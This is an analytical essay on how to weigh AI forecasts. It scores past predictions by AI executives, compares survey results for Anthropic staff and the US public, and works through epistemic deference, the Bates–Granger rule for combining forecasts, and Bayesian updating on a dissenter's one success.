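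At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first prediction had clearly not come true across the software industry by its September 2025 deadline. Even at Google, AI was writing only about half of the code in early 2026. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90 percent prediction had come true for many teams at Anthropic and at some of its customers.

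His original sentence didn't limit the claim to Anthropic, so we count it as a miss. As a forecast about his own company, it would have been good but slightly early. If Anthropic's contributors still wrote as much code by hand in spring 2026 as they had before 2025, an eightfold increase in code would mean AI wrote seven-eighths of it, or 88%. They probably wrote less by hand, so AI's share was probably higher. But lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI tends to write a lot of code and people still decide what to build.

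Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers started handing whole tasks to agents in 2025, and several companies sold agents that could use a web browser. Outside software, few companies could point to a change in what they produced. The forecast is hard to score because "may" is compatible with almost any probability. A generous grader would call it right for software companies and wrong for most others.

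In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He was wrong, because by the end of 2025 AI had won Olympiad gold but couldn't do most people's jobs. In January 2026 he said it might happen that year or the next. "Smarter" has no agreed test, and AI already beat nearly everyone on some exams, but "any one human" includes people who are excellent at things AI did badly.

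OpenAI did better with a goal that depended mostly on its own work. In autumn 2025 it said it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result itself. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

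Four predictions are too few to establish a pattern, and people remember these because the speakers are famous. Still, Amodei and OpenAI were more accurate about what their own companies would do than Altman and Musk were about the wider world. We'd expect this if insiders' advantage is mostly information, because a company's private data are little help in predicting how fast a bank or a hospital will change.

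### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own employees and to the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It also gives the average share of their own working time that each group thought AI could cover by 2030:

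| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over 50% | 5% of workers |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' time |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

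The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. If staff had based their forecasts on secret knowledge of much stronger models, we might expect them to have rated current abilities higher too, unless they considered only models the public could use.

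The 91% and 39% are shares of people who said yes, and the gap between them exaggerates the difference in belief. Suppose each person says yes if they think the discovery is more likely than not, and that probabilities within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average employee would then put the chance at about 77% and the average adult at about 44%, a gap of 33 points rather than 52. Nobody can score either group until 2030, and even then judges will have to agree on what "Nobel-level" means.

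### Interest, selection and shared assumptions

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who doubt it are more likely to leave. If selection explained the whole difference on the Nobel question, people who expected the discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to work there as people who didn't, because 91% equals odds of about 10 to one and 39% equals odds of 0.64 to one. That would be a very strong effect if the company hired from the general public, but it hires mostly people who already work with AI. Far more than 39% of them may expect such a discovery, so selection could plausibly explain much of the gap.

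Commercial interest is harder to correct for, because it can bias statements in either direction. Forecasts of rapid progress help a company raise money, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR published. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei had also called in September for the industry to slow down. But a company that admits to rapid progress may trigger its own safety rules and attract regulators. METR judged that Anthropic's August statement understated the acceleration, so readers who had discounted the company's figures as hype would have made their forecasts worse.

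Employees also share assumptions. They look at the same internal graphs, talk to each other and know what their managers believe, so averaging 1,334 of their answers removes much less error than averaging 1,334 independent answers would. The staff of one company can all see that AI has sped up their own research, but they can't tell from that whether it will do the same in fields where mistakes are expensive and results take years to check.

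### How much of the advantage survives publication

Once METR published the index, anyone could extend its trend, and forecasters elsewhere did so within days. Insiders still knew what was in the redacted passages and could see the next models before release. Early access gives them an advantage with every new model, but only briefly. Seeing a model three months early helps a great deal with a question that resolves in three months, but very little with whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2050, which depends on many models that nobody has built yet.

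Publishing more data would help outsiders catch up, but they would still disagree about what it means. OpenAI has published more than Anthropic. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers agent use, experiments, code and its own version of the capability index. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data to compare benchmarks with real work, and argued that the gap between them had widened from June to October. He called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the equivalent data. Eleven days earlier, the AI Futures Project had concluded from Anthropic's benchmark trend that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. The two relied on different companies' data, but they mainly disagree about whether success on well-specified tasks will soon carry over to other tasks, and nobody at any of these companies knows that yet.

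## How much weight should a dissenting AI forecast get?

Few readers can settle a dispute like the one between the AI Futures Project and Naam by studying the evidence, since specialists who have studied it still disagree. Readers have to decide how much to trust each side. A forecaster whose colleagues mostly disagree has to make the same decision. Philosophers have argued about how much such a forecaster should defer to others, and statisticians have a formula for combining two conflicting forecasts.

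### The case for deferring

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Each must also know the other's opinion, know that the other knows theirs, and so on. According to an Econlib summary of work by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, this is because a rational person's opinion reflects everything that person knows.

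Rational people who share their forecasts end up agreeing, though not always on the average. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50% on whether an AI will reach some score by June. One sees private evidence that favours "yes" by four to one and moves to 80%. The other sees equally strong evidence for "no" and moves to 20%. Once they compare numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both return to 50%. But if each had separately seen four-to-one evidence for "yes" and moved to 80%, the combined odds would be 16 to one, and both should move to 94%.

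Real forecasters don't converge like this. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for four months and still ended far apart on whether AI would win Olympiad gold. Either they started from different assumptions, or at least one group gave the other's opinion too little weight. Aumann's theorem doesn't show which group should have moved.

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right in about half of their past disagreements. Christensen thinks they should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He also considers two weather forecasters with equally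 good Brier scores who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. He thinks each should move towards the other's forecast unless one has some special advantage.

Christensen challenges the idea that people who disagree can each keep their own opinion if both opinions are reasonable. In Christensen's example, two doctors disagree about a gravely ill patient. One gives a 65% probability to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. The first doctor can hardly admit that the colleague's view has just as much support and still order the treatment because 65% happens to be their own number.

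Another reply, which Christensen attributes to Richard Foley, is that a peer who reaches the wrong conclusion has shown that they are unreliable on this occasion. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) gives a strong argument against this. Suppose two equally good judges disagree about 100 horse races and never learn who won. If one judge could reasonably be 70% sure of being right each time, that judge could conclude that they had got about 70 right and the other about 30. It would be absurd for the judge to conclude that they were better without checking a single result.

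Elga's equal weight view allows unequal weights when the circumstances justify them. If one friend says each person owes $28 and another says $280, the first can be confident that the second is wrong, because answers that look insane usually are. A forecaster can likewise give less weight to a colleague who hasn't looked at the data since last year, but must be able to justify doing so without relying on the disputed conclusion.

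This is harder for AI, because the disputed questions are related. Elga gives the example of two friends who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Neither considers the other a peer, since each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions. Similarly, Lifland and Erdil disagree about how much one can infer from a benchmark score, and their dates for AGI partly depend on it. On Elga's view, both can hold firm, but unfortunately anyone with unusual enough beliefs can also decide that they have no peers.

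### How far should deference go?

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than any one peer's, and should give more weight to the views of people who know more. Suppose Adam puts a claim at 80% and Beatrice, his equal, puts it at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Adam may feel that his arguments justify 70%, but his 80% already reflects those arguments, so he would be counting them twice.

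Lewis expects people to object that the experts are biased, and he responds by asking "How are you better?" Economists' poor forecasting record doesn't help an amateur whose record is no better. Likewise, a critic can fairly point out that AI researchers aren't practised forecasters, but that doesn't support a bolder date from someone who is also unpractised.

He also compares people with a reputation for being right against the consensus to venture capitalists. Their bold guesses succeed more often than chance, but most still fail. He therefore recommends becoming less confident in the consensus when one of them attacks it, without adopting the attacker's view.

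Most philosophers reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis concedes that his defence against this objection is incomplete. Christensen joked to the magazine 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in his view than his view allowed. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) shows that the result can also depend on whether forecasters average before or after they update on new evidence. If Adam and Beatrice average their forecasts to 60% and then see evidence that favours the claim by four to one, they reach 85.7%. If each updates on the evidence before they average, they reach 83.4%. Averaging log-odds gives 86.7% in either order.

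A more practical worry is that if everyone deferred to the consensus, nobody would look for its mistakes. Deference can also hide how much independent opinion there is. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's 80% and announces 60% instead of her own 40%. Charlie, who also privately thinks 40%, then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. The three private opinions average 53%, so Charlie has given Adam's opinion extra weight.

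Lewis's solution is to keep two forecasts, one that a person's own reasoning supports and one they would act on after taking account of everyone else's. The first is more useful to publish, because readers can combine it with other forecasts. A dissenter can then publish a 2030 date for AGI and plan for a later one without contradiction. Few forecasters state which number they are giving.

### When an individual can know better

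The best-known case against deferring to the consensus is Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which focuses on who would gain by correcting a mistake. Yudkowsky defers completely to the market on whether one large company's shares will outperform another's over the next three months, because anyone who found an error in those prices could get rich by correcting it.

Yudkowsky believed, from reading economists' blogs, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted the mistake could neither fix it nor profit from it, since share prices already reflected the bad policy. So there was no reason to assume that somebody would have corrected it. The bank soon changed course, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%.

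Commenters made two good objections. Japan had not been doing so badly, since output per working-age adult grew 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, against 2.0% in the United States. And a modest person could have agreed with Yudkowsky by trusting economists with a good forecasting record, so the example doesn't show the value of independent judgement.

Yudkowsky partly accepts this. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he argues that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution, just as guessing which of four runners will win a race is easier than winning it. He thinks most people will substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in their lives, even if they put years into each attempt. This suggests that a careful reader is more likely to be able to identify a good dissenter than to become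 one.

The incentive test gives different results for different AI forecasts. Traders quickly correct a chipmaker's share price before its next results. On Metaculus, a user who improves a forecast for December gets a better score soon afterwards. Nobody gains much by improving a survey's median date of 2050, so a large error there could last for years. A former derivatives trader commented that mispricings persisted longest in new products with fast-growing demand or in rapidly changing markets. AI fits that description, so AI-related prices and forecasts may contain more errors than usual.

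Poor incentives make it more likely that a consensus is wrong, but don't show in which direction. Bayesian Investor's 2017 review of *Inadequate Equilibria* adds that people who claim to see such failures should have decent evidence that they are above average. The two sides also disagree about Yudkowsky's own record. In a discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a critic of modesty called the record of Yudkowsky and his circle really strong, but understood Lewis to see it as evidence for modesty. Yudkowsky reports losing money in a bet with a friend because AI improved faster on certain measures than he had expected.

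A forecaster can partly defer to the consensus and partly dissent from it. Worsnip's *What Disagreement about Disagreement?* defends the moderate view that some disagreements call for a large change of mind, some for almost none, and many for something in between. Forecasters can express the size of that change as a number.

### Bates and Granger's weight

Bates and Granger argued in 1969, in a paper reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (Granger, 2001), that the usual practice of choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other wastes information. The worse forecast may use data that the better one ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and found that the combination could have a smaller squared error than either.

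Suppose the consensus has an error standard deviation of σ₁, the dissenter has σ₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Neither is too high or too low on average. If the dissenter gets weight w and the consensus gets 1 − w, the combined error variance is:

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is smallest when:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the standard deviation of the error is σ₁ = 0.2 for the consensus and σ₂ = 0.3 for the dissenter. If the errors are in powers of ten, the consensus is typically off by a factor of about 1.6 and the dissenter by a factor of 2. With no correlation, the dissenter's weight is w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, even though the dissenter is clearly the worse forecaster. The combined variance is 0.0277, which is 31% lower than the 0.04 for the consensus alone.

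The benefit shrinks quickly as the errors become more alike:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the dissenter | Fall in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 1% |
| 0.67 | 0 | None |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 5% |

The dissenter's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals σ₁/σ₂, here two-thirds. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that, in general, both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. A typical member of a very large crowd is exactly at that limit, because the crowd's average already contains what they know. A dissenter gets weight only by being more accurate than a typical member or making different mistakes.

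A negative weight moves the consensus away from the dissenter, which makes sense if the dissenter exaggerates the crowd's mistakes. But nobody knows the correlation between their errors well enough to rely on it. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations that are hard to estimate, and Wang and colleagues report that later studies supported this advice. With a dissenter, however, ignoring the correlation can make the forecast worse. If the true correlation is 0.6, a weight of 0.31 makes the combination about 8% worse than the consensus alone.

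Halving the weight is a reasonable compromise. At 0.15, the variance still falls by 23% if the errors are unrelated, and it rises by only 0.3% if their correlation is 0.6. The exact weight matters little. With unrelated errors, any weight from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the variance by at least 27%, close to the best possible 31%. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) concludes more generally that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the difference is meaningful.

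The LEAP experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If a dissenter had forecast 6 hours, giving that forecast a weight of 0.31 on a logarithmic scale would have raised the combined forecast modestly, to about 4 hours.

There are no past errors on AGI dates from which to estimate the standard deviations. A reader can use the dissenter's record on shorter-term questions instead, but skill at those may not carry over to AGI, and a short record may be mostly luck. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what should change the weight than for calculating it precisely.

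### What one success proves

A dissenter's reputation often rests on one surprising success, and Bayes' rule shows how much that success should count. Before the 2025 Olympiad, the chance of an AI winning gold was 8.6% under one view of AI progress and 2.3% under another. The win multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7.

Suppose a reader gave the first view a 5% chance of being the better guide to AI, and the second a 95% chance. After AI won gold, the odds for the first view would rise from 0.053:1 to 0.197:1, a probability of about 16%. If AI had failed to win gold, the 5% would have fallen to 4.7%.

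The success should change the reader's forecasts less than one might expect. If the first view gives some later milestone a 60% chance and the second gives it 10%, the reader's own forecast would rise from 12.5% before the Olympiad to about 18% afterwards. This fits Lewis's advice to take successful contrarians seriously without converting to their view. Two further successes of the same strength would raise the weight on the first view from 16% to 73%, but only if the successes didn't all come from the same burst of progress.

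Yudkowsky advises updating hard on a first data point, since one is far better than none. Multiplying the odds by 3.7 is a hard update, but it raises a 5% probability to only about 16%.

The calculation also assumes that the reader chose the question before knowing the answer. Suppose a dissenter made ten unrelated predictions, each with an 8.6% chance on their view and 2.3% on the consensus view, and only one came true. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.914/0.977, or 0.94, so all ten predictions together multiply them by 2.1 and raise the 5% to only 10%. With 20 predictions and one success, the factor is about 1.05, which is almost no evidence for the dissenter, but someone who hears only about the success will still calculate a factor of 3.7.

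Picking the most striking question has the same effect. The Olympiad result is famous partly because the forecasts for it were so far off. Across all 38 resolved questions in that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Choosing a forecaster after they have succeeded is a subtler mistake. A reader who thinks the forecaster is brilliant because of that success may feel that the starting probability should have been 30%. Converting 30% to odds and multiplying by 3.7 then counts the success twice and gives 62%. The starting point should be the probability the reader would have given this person before the success, when they were one of many people with unusual views.

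### Checks for an AI forecast

A dissenting forecast deserves more weight if the reason for it is stated, because other people can then look for mistakes. The AI Futures Project published its model, and Lifland corrected errors that had affected its dates. When Musk guessed that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, critics had nothing comparable to correct. A good reason also explains why capable people have overlooked it. An argument that every expert already knows is unlikely to be decisive, so the dissenter should be able to give the experts' best answer to it and explain why that answer fails.

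**Is the consensus thin or stale?** Only 22 people forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score on Metaculus, and the AI Digest forecasts made before o3 were out of date within weeks. If the consensus's error standard deviation is really 0.3 instead of 0.2, the formula gives an equally accurate dissenter a weight of 0.5. But a dissenter may beat an old consensus by using news that everyone now has. The fair comparison is with what the same crowd would forecast today, so a reader should look for a newer forecast before crediting the dissenter.

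**A known bias in the consensus should be corrected before weighing a dissenting forecast.** *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarises Bates and Granger's procedure, which includes correcting each set of forecasts for bias before combining them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. If a similar crowd's forecasts of time horizons have typically been too low by a factor of 1.5, its forecast of 3.4 hours should be raised to 5.1. A dissenting forecast of 6 hours then adds little. However, crowds may already have adjusted, since their errors on benchmarks in 2025 went both ways.

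The dissenter's forecasts need the same correction. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

**Does the dissenter have new information?** Lewis suggests making the information public and watching whether informed people change their minds. METR's findings about Anthropic passed this test in November 2026, when several forecasters moved their dates within days. If people who have studied the evidence hardly change their forecasts, the dissenter should become less confident in it. Yudkowsky's point about incentives still applies, because a panel that nobody pays to update may not have read the evidence, so it's better to watch people who clearly have. Once the consensus reflects the information, the dissenter needs another reason to get extra weight.

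It can also be unclear whose opinion should count. Lewis imagines asking in the early 1940s whether explosives would soon become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests checking whether the groups have talked to each other and which group has been changing its mind. On AI, superforecasters have moved towards the experts' views since 2022, which is some evidence that the experts had better information.

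**Could the forecast soon be proved wrong?** Olympiad gold was a lopsided test, because success multiplied the odds in the dissenter's favour by 3.7 and failure would have barely changed them. A better test is whether an event happens within a year when the dissenter gives it a 60% chance and the consensus gives it 20%. If it happens, the odds move threefold towards the dissenter, and if it doesn't, they move twofold towards the consensus. Betting on the event gives the dissenter another reason to state an honest probability.

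The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The LEAP experts' forecasts for AGI imply about 3% over the same period, if the two milestones are roughly comparable. If we use 50% for the project, the odds favouring it over the LEAP experts would rise about 17-fold if AI reached the milestone in time, and would roughly halve if it didn't. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would make the result harder to judge, so it would help if the project defined a slowdown in advance.
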